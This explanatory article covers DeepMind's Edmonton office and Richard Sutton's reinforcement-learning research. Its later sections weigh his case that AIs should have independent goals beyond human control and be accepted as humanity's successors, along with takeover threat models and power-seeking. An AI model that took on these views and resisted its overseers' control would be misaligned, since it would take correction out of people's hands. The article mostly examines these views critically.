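# DeepMind's Edmonton office and Richard Sutton's case against AI doom

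## The DeepMind office in Edmonton and Sutton's later posts

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program receives rewards and learns which actions bring more reward over time. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, did much to found the field. From 2017 to 2023 he led an Edmonton research office for DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. He has also argued in public that people have little reason to fear powerful AI, that trying to control it is wrong and will fail, and that people should accept it as their successor. Sutton speaks for himself in these arguments, not for DeepMind or for Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, the two professors who led the office with him.

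The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the long-run total. A program learning a board game might receive 1 for winning and 0 for every move before that. Because such a reward comes late, many agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Sutton's wife sums up the idea as "if it feels good, do it, remember it, and do it again", a line he shared in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*.

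Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on large language models, which developers train to predict text. Leading labs now use reinforcement learning to improve these models, as Hemmadi reports in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta* (2025). But Sutton doubts that language models lead to full intelligence, and he expresses that doubt throughout his account of DeepMind and the positions he has taken since.

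Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want or value. Speaking to Kennedy-Glans (2023) in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, Sutton framed it as a choice between allowing AIs independent goals and requiring them to have ours, and he called this the same question as whether people should be free or tightly controlled. This wording leans towards his answer because it turns a partly technical question (how do you get a system to do what its makers intend?) into one about liberty. AI doom is the prediction that AI more capable than people will kill them or permanently take away their power. Sutton calls those who expect it "doomers".

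### Why DeepMind chose Edmonton

Sutton joined the University of Alberta in August 2003 from AT&T's research labs in New Jersey. Money for AI research was scarce in the United States at the time. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, he later attributed the move to a tenured post, the people the university was hiring, and his distaste for American politics after the invasion of Iraq.

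Reinforcement learning had a poor reputation in those years. Marc Bellemare, who moved from Montreal in 2007 to do a PhD in it, told Hemmadi that people knew it as "the discipline that doesn't work". Sutton and several colleagues had nonetheless built a lab of about 30 people inside the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning, later renamed the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Amii is a nonprofit with close ties to the university, and Sutton is its chief scientific adviser.

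The lab produced more graduates than Alberta had jobs for, and some of them went to DeepMind when it was still a little-known startup. Two Alberta graduates played major parts in what were, by 2017, DeepMind's two most famous results. David Silver, whose doctorate Sutton supervised, became its head of reinforcement learning and worked on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Vlad Mnih, who had taken a master's degree at Alberta, led the team whose system learned to play Atari video games from the screen.

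DeepMind announced the office on 5 July 2017 as its first research lab outside the UK. The company pointed out that Sutton had become its first adviser in 2010, that it already employed nearly a dozen University of Alberta graduates, and that it had been helping to fund PhDs in the university's machine learning lab. Sutton's personal tie to the company was probably the main reason it chose Edmonton. His colleague Jonathan Schaeffer told the university's magazine that DeepMind would probably not have come to the city without him. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton* (2017) that Sutton had encouraged the founders when they were a handful of people with an idea, and that his base was the obvious choice.

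The office opened later that month with ten people. Three were the professors who led it: Sutton; Bowling, who works on games, especially poker; and Pilarski, who works on prosthetic limbs that learn to predict their user's movements. Adam White returned to Canada to join them and take an adjunct post at the university. The other six had co-authored DeepStack, a program from Bowling's circle that plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at a professional level. The three professors kept their professorships and their positions at Amii, and continued to teach and supervise graduate students. DeepMind also promised to fund long-term AI programmes at the university but did not name a sum.

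Alberta had already put more than $40 million into AI over 15 years. In March 2017 the federal government added a $125 million national AI strategy, which Amii (2017) described as a programme to promote collaboration between Montreal, Toronto-Waterloo and Edmonton. The Logic later recounted that a well-known scientist led each of the three resulting hubs: Sutton at Amii, Geoffrey Hinton at the Vector Institute in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio at Mila in Montreal. Hinton and Bengio have since signed public letters warning of AI's dangers, and they now disagree with Sutton on the question on which he is most outspoken.

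### The work and the people

DeepMind Alberta took up half a floor of Amii's building in downtown Edmonton. One group worked under Sutton on the fundamentals of reinforcement learning, and another worked under Bowling on programs that could master more kinds of games. The staff grew from 10 to 27. Staff in London handled the large projects that needed huge computing power, while those in Edmonton did earlier-stage research. Brian Tanner, who joined as a research developer, described the Edmonton office to Hemmadi as an "ideas-driven team". Former staff said they still had far more computing power than in a university lab, and more experienced colleagues.

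For example, Sutton's doctoral student Abhishek Naik studied continual learning, in which an agent learns throughout its life instead of stopping when training ends. Algorithms for this need tests that don't end either, so Naik and engineers at the office, including Tanner, built an open-source library of never-ending problems.

Sutton's remarks about his employer changed over time. *Why DeepMind Alberta won’t be part of Google’s AI future* (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023) quotes a 2021 interview in which he called his work there fundamental research with a long horizon and said that both DeepMind and Alphabet, Google's parent company, saw it that way. In 2025 he told Hemmadi that DeepMind had never pressed him for commercial applications, but that he had failed to persuade its senior leaders to concentrate on continual learning, and that the company was too busy chasing "the hype and the buzz"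 to do careful science. The two accounts can both be true, since a company may be patient about basic research and still disagree with one of its scientists about which basic research to do. However, Sutton made these criticisms only after the office had closed.

No source on the office's work shows safety research there.

### The closure

On Friday 20 January 2023 Google said it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Staff in Edmonton learned the following Monday that their office was closing. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* (2023) made the news public on Tuesday 24 January, drawing on an internal memo. DeepMind offered its Edmonton researchers and engineers jobs at other offices. Everyone else there lost their job, as Snyder reported in *Alphabet closure of DeepMind Alberta marks setback for province’s AI sector* (2023). The company also cut some back-office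 posts in the UK. Several former employees later said that DeepMind had handled the closure well.

At first nobody outside DeepMind knew how many people this affected. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, guessed fewer than 100 from the size of the office. BetaKit found 18 Edmonton employees on DeepMind's LinkedIn page. A week later, Snyder's interview with Sutton, *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind* (2023), gave the better figure of 27, which Hemmadi also reports.

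In a statement in Global News' *DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton* (2023), DeepMind said it was closing the office because Edmonton was the only international site it managed itself. The other sites, including Montreal and Toronto, were in offices that Google ran, which made Edmonton "far more resource-intensive to operate". Staff heard the same explanation.

Outsiders suspected a different reason. Google was hurrying to answer ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and the Edmonton office did not work on language models. Snyder and Hemmadi wrote that Alphabet's new urgency might partly explain why the lab no longer seemed vital. Linke thought it "entirely possible" that a focus on language models had come at the expense of other areas, but he called this speculation from outside.

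The conjecture is reasonable and fits the timing, but nobody from the company confirmed it in any of this coverage. The offer to keep every researcher and engineer also counts somewhat against it, because a company that wanted to drop a line of research would have had little reason to move the whole team to Montreal. The explanation about buildings accounts for why Edmonton closed and Montreal did not, but it doesn't show how much the company still valued the work. When Sutton spoke to Kennedy-Glans that March, he said that whatever the reasons, the closure would shift DeepMind away from reinforcement learning and towards things like language models, and he expected people to see that as a mistake in the long run.

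Tanner had drafted a proposal to study how much language models could gain from reinforcement learning, although many researchers at the office thought such models merely regurgitated their training material. The office closed before the project could begin. Training language models with reinforcement learning has since become standard at the leading labs.

Sutton announced on Twitter that he, Bowling and Pilarski would stay in Alberta. According to Hemmadi, almost all the former staff still lived in Edmonton in September 2025. Tanner, Alex Kearney and two other colleagues founded Artificial Agency, which makes AI tools for video game developers and had 25 employees by then. Adam White and Alden Christianson, with the Alberta professor Martha White, started RL Core Technologies, which uses reinforcement learning to run industrial sites such as water treatment plants. Sony's AI division hired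 several people for a small Alberta hub, and Amii and the university hired others. The engineer Finbarr Timbers joined the nonprofit Ai2 to apply reinforcement learning to language models. A week after the closure became public, Amii announced $30 million from governments and donors to help it and the university hire 20 faculty members.

### When Sutton left DeepMind

Accounts conflict on when Sutton left DeepMind. The date matters because he gave his best-known talk in favour of succession by AI, a keynote at a conference in Shanghai, on 7 July 2023, according to a copy of his list of talks on the blog fishpoint. If he still held his post then, he gave the talk while a senior scientist at one of the world's leading AI companies.

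Sutton no longer held his post at DeepMind. In the interview that Snyder published on 1 February 2023, he said that Google would no longer employ him, though he would keep up "relationships" with the company. The biography attached to Sutton (2023), the abstract of a talk at Stanford on 17 March, lists him at DeepMind Alberta "until its dissolution in 2023". By June, Golob (2023) called him the office's former leader in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*.

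There is little evidence on the other side. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat's account of a session in Toronto on 21 June 2023, introduces Sutton as a distinguished research scientist at DeepMind, but the title probably came from an outdated speaker's biography. It also appears on the Royal Society's *Professor Rich Sutton FRS* page, which lists none of the posts he took up afterwards. The sources don't record his last day of employment, but the Stanford biography treats the job as over by the middle of March, more than three months before Shanghai.

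### Openmind, Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

Sutton told Kennedy-Glans in March 2023 that he wanted a nonprofit for pure research, with donors who cared more about results than profit and with nothing to hide or patent. He agreed when she compared it to OpenAI before it turned commercial. He announced the organisation, now the Openmind Research Institute, in a keynote in Edmonton on 26 May, where he also said that fears of human extinction were unfounded. Two former DeepMind colleagues joined him, the research scientist Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin, who ran operations. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that they aimed to carry out the Alberta Plan, the research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski had published in 2022.

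Openmind began work in November 2023 with $4.8 million from the Canadian arm of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The funding drew attention because Canada had restricted Huawei's work with universities in 2021. Huawei could still work with individual researchers, according to Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*, and Sutton ran the institute separately from his university job. Openmind said Huawei could not influence the research, and neither Openmind nor Huawei was to claim intellectual property in the results. The Openmind Research Institute names Modayil, Sutton and Randy Goebel as its founders and supports a small group of research fellows. Most of the open questions on its website concern how minds learn, but one is about how synthetic and human minds can coexist and cooperate.

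By then Sutton also had a job in industry again. On 25 September 2023 he and John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, announced at Amii that he was joining Carmack's company, Keen Technologies. Keen had five people and US$20 million from investors. It aimed to build a prototype of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the range of problems people can, by 2030. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) adds that the partners would look for and document its "signs of life". Carmack was more modest when he spoke to Snyder for *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* (2023). He said he loosely hoped for the general intelligence of a toddler or young child by about 2030, and that nobody yet knew which problems stood in the way.

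Sutton called it "audacious" to compete with companies that had thousands of technical staff, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030*. He kept his professorship and his post at Amii. He and Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor, won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sutton afterwards told BetaKit that there was a one in four chance of someone creating human-like intelligence by 2030, Keen's target date, and a one in two chance by 2040.

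Sutton left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab in Toronto with Khurram Javed, a former student who had also worked at Keen. There was no public quarrel, and Sutton praised Carmack. He wrote that both companies believe in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience at run time. The difference, he wrote in a post quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, was that he and Javed think current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need new ideas, not more tweaks.

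Oak Lab wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Its first research post, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* summarises, addresses a much smaller part of that goal. Standard training methods attribute each error to all of a network's parameters, so the network learns noise along with the real pattern. Sutton and Javed revised an older algorithm of Sutton's so that it learns which signals are predictive and gives credit only to those. In their own tests, it found the pattern where the standard method could not separate it from the noise.

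## Intelligence as learning from reward

The research in Edmonton started from a definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes the definition from a 1998 text. The word "computational" excludes success that comes from strength, money or equipment, so giving a robot a stronger arm does not make it more intelligent. In the abstract of his Stanford talk, Sutton narrowed the definition to the part of the ability that does not depend on any one domain. He also contrasted it with the idea that intelligence is the ability to mimic people.

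The two ideas can lead to different judgments of the same program. A program that writes convincing medical advice has copied something doctors do. Under McCarthy's definition, its intelligence depends on whether it can make a patient well, including in cases no doctor has seen before.

It also needs an account of what a goal is and whether, for example, a thermostat has one. Matuschak's note *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence* summarises a 2016 post in which Sutton, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, said that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. On this view, having a goal doesn't require consciousness or an inner statement of the goal, and it can be a matter of degree.

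### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning makes goals precise by turning them into numbers. The reward comes from outside the agent, whereas the value function is the agent's own forecast of future reward and can be wrong. Taking a queen in chess, for example, usually raises the value of the position without bringing any reward.

How does an agent learn good forecasts? Sutton's best-known answer, from a 1988 paper, is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent revises its forecast with the rule

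V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the one it has moved to, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The step size α sets how far the agent moves its old forecast towards the new evidence.

Suppose the agent expects no reward from s, so V(s) = 0. It takes a step, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a situation it values at 10. With γ = 0.9, its forecast should have been 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so V(s) was 10 too low. With α = 0.1, the agent corrects a tenth of the error, raising V(s) to 1. If the same thing happens again, the error is 9 and V(s) rises to 1.9. With enough repetitions, V(s) approaches 10.

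The agent corrected each guess using a slightly later guess that contained one piece of real information, so it didn't have to wait for the end of the game or be told the right answer. Over many games, the reward for winning spread back to the early moves that made winning likely.

### Whether rewards can express every goal

This is a theory of intelligence only if rewards can stand in for goals in general. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that they can, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal. "Expected" means averaged over chance outcomes, and "scalar" means a single number rather than separate scores for safety, speed and so on. Bowling and colleagues point out that the hypothesis, combined with McCarthy's definition, makes reinforcement learning sufficient for AI, so anyone who solved the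 problem of maximizing reward would have solved the problem of intelligence.

A mathematical objection comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which proved that some tasks have no matching reward if the reward may depend only on the agent's most recent experience (a "Markov" reward). In a simplified version of one of its counterexamples, an agent walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and must press red in one room and blue in the other. It may choose which room gets which colour. If the rewards for single presses make both correct patterns the best possible, they make pressing only red and pressing only blue just as good, because the two correct patterns together use the same four rewards as the two incorrect ones. The reply is to let the agent remember its last press, so that it can receive a reward of 1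 for changing colour. Later work by several of the same researchers showed that enlarging the state in this way can resolve the counterexample.

In a paper with John Martin of Amii and two DeepMind researchers, Bowling sets out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, each of which assigns probabilities to different histories of what the agent observes and does. Four conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice. The preferences must cover every pair of gambles (completeness). If the first of three gambles is preferred to the second, and the second to the third, the first must be preferred to the third (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them (independence). For any good, middling and bad outcome, some mixture of the good and the bad must be exactly as attractive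 as the middling one (continuity).

These conditions guarantee that a single number, the utility u, can rank all histories. They don't guarantee a usable reward, since an agent might need to remember its whole past to work out what the latest step was worth. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a condition on time. Take two histories and put the same step t in front of both: the gap between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that step, or else stay the same. Given this, utility takes the form

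u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h. This has the same shape as the r + γV(s′) in the learning rule. The main theorem states that a goal can be written as a Markov reward if and only if it meets all five conditions.

People do seem to have goals that violate these axioms. Someone might want a taxi to be as fast as possible provided its average accident risk stays below a limit. Under that goal, a careful plan is better than a reckless one that exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi follows the chosen plan (heads) or a third, extremely safe one (tails). The average risk across both outcomes may then be below the limit even if the chosen plan is the reckless one, which becomes the better choice because it is faster. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained objectives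 like this do not always fit their notion of a goal. The reply seems to rest on definition, but the example gives it some support, because the taxi drives recklessly on heads only because it would have driven safely on tails, and few passengers would want that.

Completeness seems the more doubtful condition. The paper mentions that some philosophers think nobody can rank justice and mercy against each other, and being unable to rank two outcomes is different from finding them equally good. So the hypothesis holds only for goals that are already thoroughly coherent, not for all goals. Researchers at DeepMind have also criticised the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three assumptions that have shaped the field. Another is that learning means finding a solution instead of adapting, a view Sutton also rejects.

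The reward hypothesis is about what goals are. *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes a bolder claim about where abilities come from. It suggests that maximizing one general reward is enough to produce "most if not all abilities" that people study in natural and artificial intelligence. Researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as parsing sentences for language or picking out objects for perception. With a single general reward, an agent that has to find food in a complicated world will need to see, remember and perhaps negotiate, and so it will learn to.

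Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that reward maximization does not explain many of the abilities on the list, including knowledge, perception, language and imitation, and calls the attempt a "reductio ad lucrum" (a reduction to profit). A reward specifies what counts as success but not how an agent achieves it, so two agents with the same reward can end up with very different abilities if one learns better or has a richer environment. A defender can answer that the hypothesis assumes a powerful learner and a rich environment. That is fair, but it means that much of the explanation of intelligence lies in the learner, which is the subject of most of Sutton's own research.

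### *The Bitter Lesson* and the Alberta Plan

Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that researchers should build as little as possible into the learner. His two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, became one of the most influential in the field. Many chess researchers tried to program in what human masters know, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning by self-play added. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

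Sutton sees the same pattern in these cases. Building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from methods that can use more computing power as it gets cheaper. He names two such methods, search and learning. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

The essay's four success stories cannot establish a law, and because its prediction is about "the long run", there is no date by which it could fail. The lesson is also a matter of degree, since Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Even so, the trend he described in 2019 has continued.

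*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) turned this outlook into a research programme for the next five to ten years. All three signed it with both their DeepMind Alberta and university affiliations. Sutton called the plan "a direct run at this great prize" of understanding intelligence, in a talk covered in Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022). In its one sentence on the dangers of AI, the three acknowledge that every powerful technology can be abused and state their conviction that more far-sighted and complex intelligence "will overall be good for the world". Bowling and Pilarski therefore endorsed that view, but the plan does not mention succession.

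The plan's agent has four parts, and it may learn all of them:

- Perception condenses everything the agent has experienced into a summary of its present situation, the state.
- The reactive policies choose actions quickly, given the state.
- The value functions forecast reward and so tell the policies how they are doing.
- The transition model predicts what state and reward will follow from an action.

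Planning means using the transition model to imagine the results of possible actions, and improving the policies and value functions as if those results had happened. It runs in the background because it is slow. For example, a chess player can make a safe waiting move while still working out a stronger one.

The plan follows a principle it calls temporal uniformity, which treats every moment in the agent's life the same way. The agent has no separate training period, and if it learns at all, it learns at every step. The main reason is that the world, which contains other agents as complicated as the agent itself, is too large for any agent to store in advance everything it will need. The agent has to learn about the part of the world it is in now and learn again when that changes. The plan acknowledges that uniformity is partly a self-imposed discipline and that breaking it may sometimes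 be better.

The plan's twelve steps begin with the simplest problem that still contains the difficulty. In step 1 the agent predicts a number from a fixed set of input signals while the right answer slowly drifts. It adjusts the weight on each signal with a rule like the earlier one:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × signal

Normally an expert picks one step size for all the signals. Under the plan, the agent learns a separate one for each, large for signals that matter and small for the rest. In step 2, it also invents new signals and discards poor ones. Steps 3 to 6 extend this to predicting and controlling events over time, and steps 7 to 9 add planning and a first complete prototype. In steps 10 and 11 the agent sets itself subproblems, and in step 12 it helps another agent, possibly a person, to think better. The Frost Hollow experiments of Pilarski and colleagues had already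 included a preliminary version of step 12, in which an agent that learned to make predictions sent signals to a second agent that made the decisions.

Step 11, Oak, is Sutton's candidate for a full mind, and his new company is named after it. The agent picks out a feature of its experience that seems important and makes reaching it a subproblem. It learns a behaviour that solves the subproblem (an "option"), then learns to predict where that behaviour leads, and uses the prediction to plan. It keeps what proves useful and throws out the rest. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby trying to get a toy to make its sound again, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

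He also told that audience that he had no large-scale example of Oak to show them because it needs reliable continual learning, which the field has lacked for 40 years. Standard neural networks tend to forget old knowledge as they learn new things, or gradually lose the ability to learn. Oak Lab's first research post, published at least two months later, was about separating useful signals from noise, which is close to steps 1 and 2. Nearly four years into a five-to-ten-year plan, its lead author was still working on the early steps.

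### Sutton's criticism of language models and the proofs of 2026

Large language models break most of the plan's rules. They begin by learning to predict text that people wrote, do most of their learning before anyone uses them, and learn from the text what people have already discovered. Sutton has called them a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech. In the MIT lecture he was less sure how they fit *The Bitter Lesson*, because they rely on both massive computing power and human knowledge. He said "we just have to see" whether another approach would overtake them.

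In June 2026 Sutton made a more careful argument, reported in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He said discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. A model trained only to imitate examples can produce variations but cannot evaluate them, so a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost". He limited this argument to "ordinary" generative AI, and named several systems that do make discoveries because something in them evaluates results, including AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code. He also listed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is an odd inclusion because DeepMind trained it mainly on known protein structures, which is supervised learning.

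The following months tested both claims. In September an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. Almost all came from one AI agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Human experts have worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis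 itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed them with several checkers.

Mimicry cannot explain these results in general, though there is a dispute about one of them. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on Navier–Stokes for almost a year and kept their drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI did not answer when he asked again whether it had trained the model on those drafts. If it had, the proof would draw more on their work than it appears to. No such draft explains the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

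The autumn systems were very likely trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's October announcement did not explain how the company trained its model, but there is good evidence about the model's predecessors. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to reason at length and used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning that led to successful output, according to the newsletter issue *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a version of that model heavily. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team behind OpenAI's earlier model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, also credited general-purpose reinforcement learning.

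That supports Sutton's account of discovery. Rewarding a model for reasoning that works trains it to recognize which of its ideas to drop. On Navier–Stokes, the agents took about 88 hours to reach their resolution, and translating it into Lean afterwards took another 17. So they had apparently been judging their own arguments for days before a formal check of the finished proof. The support is weaker than it looks, though, because Sutton's June argument is hard to refute. Whenever a system makes a discovery, he can point to whatever evaluates its ideas and conclude that the system was not "ordinary" generative AI. A real test would give the same open problems to a model trained only to predict text and to that model after reinforcement learning.

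The proofs count more heavily against the "dead end" claim. The models that produced them started from human text and had a separate training period before use, which the Alberta Plan rules out. Sutton objects that language models do not keep learning from experience. If he is right, they proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing so. He did much to create the reinforcement learning that helped them, but it was added to a kind of system he had advised against.

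Sutton can still reasonably reply that mathematics is an unusually easy field in which to do without continual learning. A theorem does not change while someone is proving it, and a computer can check the answer, though Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that written proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, and that most real tasks are harder still. Household robots and company managers work in conditions that keep changing, and their work is rarely graded. Sutton's case for continual learning is strongest for this kind of work, and the proofs do little to weaken it.

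## Sutton's argument against fearing and controlling AI

In a post on X, Sutton reduced the case for fearing AI to three steps: researchers are trying to build entities smarter than people, such entities may become powerful, and that would be very bad. He accepts the first two steps and denies the third.

Sutton gave a talk in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. His slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, gave the same odds of human-level AI by 2030 and 2040 that he repeated a decade later, after the Turing Award. They describe future AIs as "beings inevitably much more powerful than our current selves" and say that nobody is likely to succeed in forbidding or controlling them, because too much value is at stake and there are too many independent actors. So Sutton disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, but not because he expects less of AI than they do.

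But his summary leaves out the role of the AI's goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the usual argument in order to criticise it. In that version, it appears to be hard to give a powerful system any specific goals, training tends to produce goals other than the intended ones, and superhuman systems with bad goals could take control of the future. Someone can accept all of this without being very worried about a powerful AI with good goals. Hinton adds that the goals needn't be especially bad, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more control. "If you want to get anything done, get more power", he said in a talk covered by the Ottawa Business Journal.

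To reject the third step, then, Sutton needs reasons to think either that people would be reasonably safe among AIs with their own goals or that trying to prevent such AIs would be worse. He has given several, mostly in talks and interviews. They are fairly independent, so one can fail without undermining the others.

### Slaves and adversaries

In the 2015 slides, Sutton defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He argued that slavery is wrong and that it fails in the long run because slave and master are adversaries. He concluded that people who make superintelligent slaves will have "super-intelligent adversaries". He added that many people in the room were trying to make slavery work.

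The practical half of this argument applies whether or not AIs have feelings, since a chess program feels nothing and is still a formidable opponent. But it does depend on the AI being unwilling. Sutton's definition fits a system whose goals conflict with its makers' and which would stop obeying if it could. It doesn't fit the kind of system alignment researchers are trying to build, whose own goal is to do its task and which would therefore carry on without coercion.

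In reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, an agent has no wishes that come before its reward, so a designer who chooses the reward isn't overriding anything. The slavery argument is a good one against building an unwilling AI and then restraining it, but most "doomers" would agree with that. Hinton doubts that anyone could hold back a smarter system that wanted control, so he said in the same talk that people have to find out how to stop AIs "ever wanting to get control".

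A moral defence of Sutton is that it may be wrong to create a mind that is content to serve, just as it would be wrong to breed people who enjoyed servitude. That is a serious worry if AIs turn out to have interests, but it doesn't support the practical half of his argument, because a contented servant is not an adversary. The other defence is that nobody knows how to make a powerful system reliably want its task, so developers who try will end up with systems whose goals are partly wrong and which only restraints keep in line. Those systems would be slaves by Sutton's definition. This defence seems better, but it depends on the doomers' premise that alignment is unsolved, and releasing a system with the wrong goals does not correct its goals.

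Sutton also compares AIs to children. He asked David Price, who interviewed him for a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Landymore repeats this and other remarks from the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Parents wouldn't want such a button, but they have grounds for trust that an AI developer lacks. A child starts out weak, takes many years to grow up, and inherits much the same emotions as everyone else. Societies also keep police and prisons for children who grow up to be dangerous.

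### Who may set an AI's goals

At the Toronto session in June 2023, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to define an AI's goals. He argued that people pursue different goals and mostly manage to live together, so AIs could have the same freedom without necessarily causing conflict. AIs and people would not have to be perfectly aligned, because people aren't perfectly aligned with each other either. According to Rifat, Sutton said this freedom would not extend to every system. Self-driving cars would stay tools, while some other AIs might be more like citizens.

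The question of who should have the authority to set AIs' goals is a good one, because people disagree deeply about values, and anyone who could set the goals of every powerful AI would have enormous power over everybody else. But somebody sets those goals even if nobody has the rightful authority to do so. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the agent, so somebody has to write it, or at least write the process that generates it. If no single body does this for all AIs, each developer does it for its own, which may well be the better arrangement.

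Sutton has more recently come closer to admitting this. In a lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that people should change the world AIs live in "instead of changing the AI". He argued that people who grow up where it isn't rational to cooperate won't cooperate, and he wants AIs to find cooperation natural. The two approaches differ little for an agent that learns throughout its life, because changing what it experiences also changes the agent.

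Openmind's "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project with a Chinese technology firm, is one example. It gives sturdy robots months of trial and error to learn basic skills, as toddlers do. Jin (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, reports Sutton's hope that people will treat such robots as individuals who can grow, bring them up with care, and guide them to join human society and serve it. An alignment researcher could describe the aim in nearly the same words, so the disagreement would be about method and about whether a good upbringing is enough for a mind that starts without a human child's instincts.

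The exception for self-driving cars raises the question of what makes a car a tool and some other AI a citizen. If the answer is general intelligence, people would have the least control over the systems that can do the most damage. If the answer is moral status (whether the system has interests that count), somebody needs a way to detect it, and a system without it could still have great power. Rifat's account does not record where Sutton would draw the line.

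### Peace between unequal powers

As Sutton says, people with different goals live in peace, but they are also roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes observed in the 17th century that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of allies. It matters whether the peace comes from tolerance of different goals or from this rough equality.

An example with invented numbers helps to separate the two. Two sides dispute 10 units of some resource. Fighting costs each of them 1, and the winner takes all 10, so a side that wins with probability p can expect

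10p − 1

from a fight. If they cooperate instead, they produce 14 units to share.

Suppose they are equally strong. Each then expects 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 from fighting and would much rather have an equal share, worth 7. They can keep the peace even if they have quite different plans for the resource, which is the situation Sutton has in mind.

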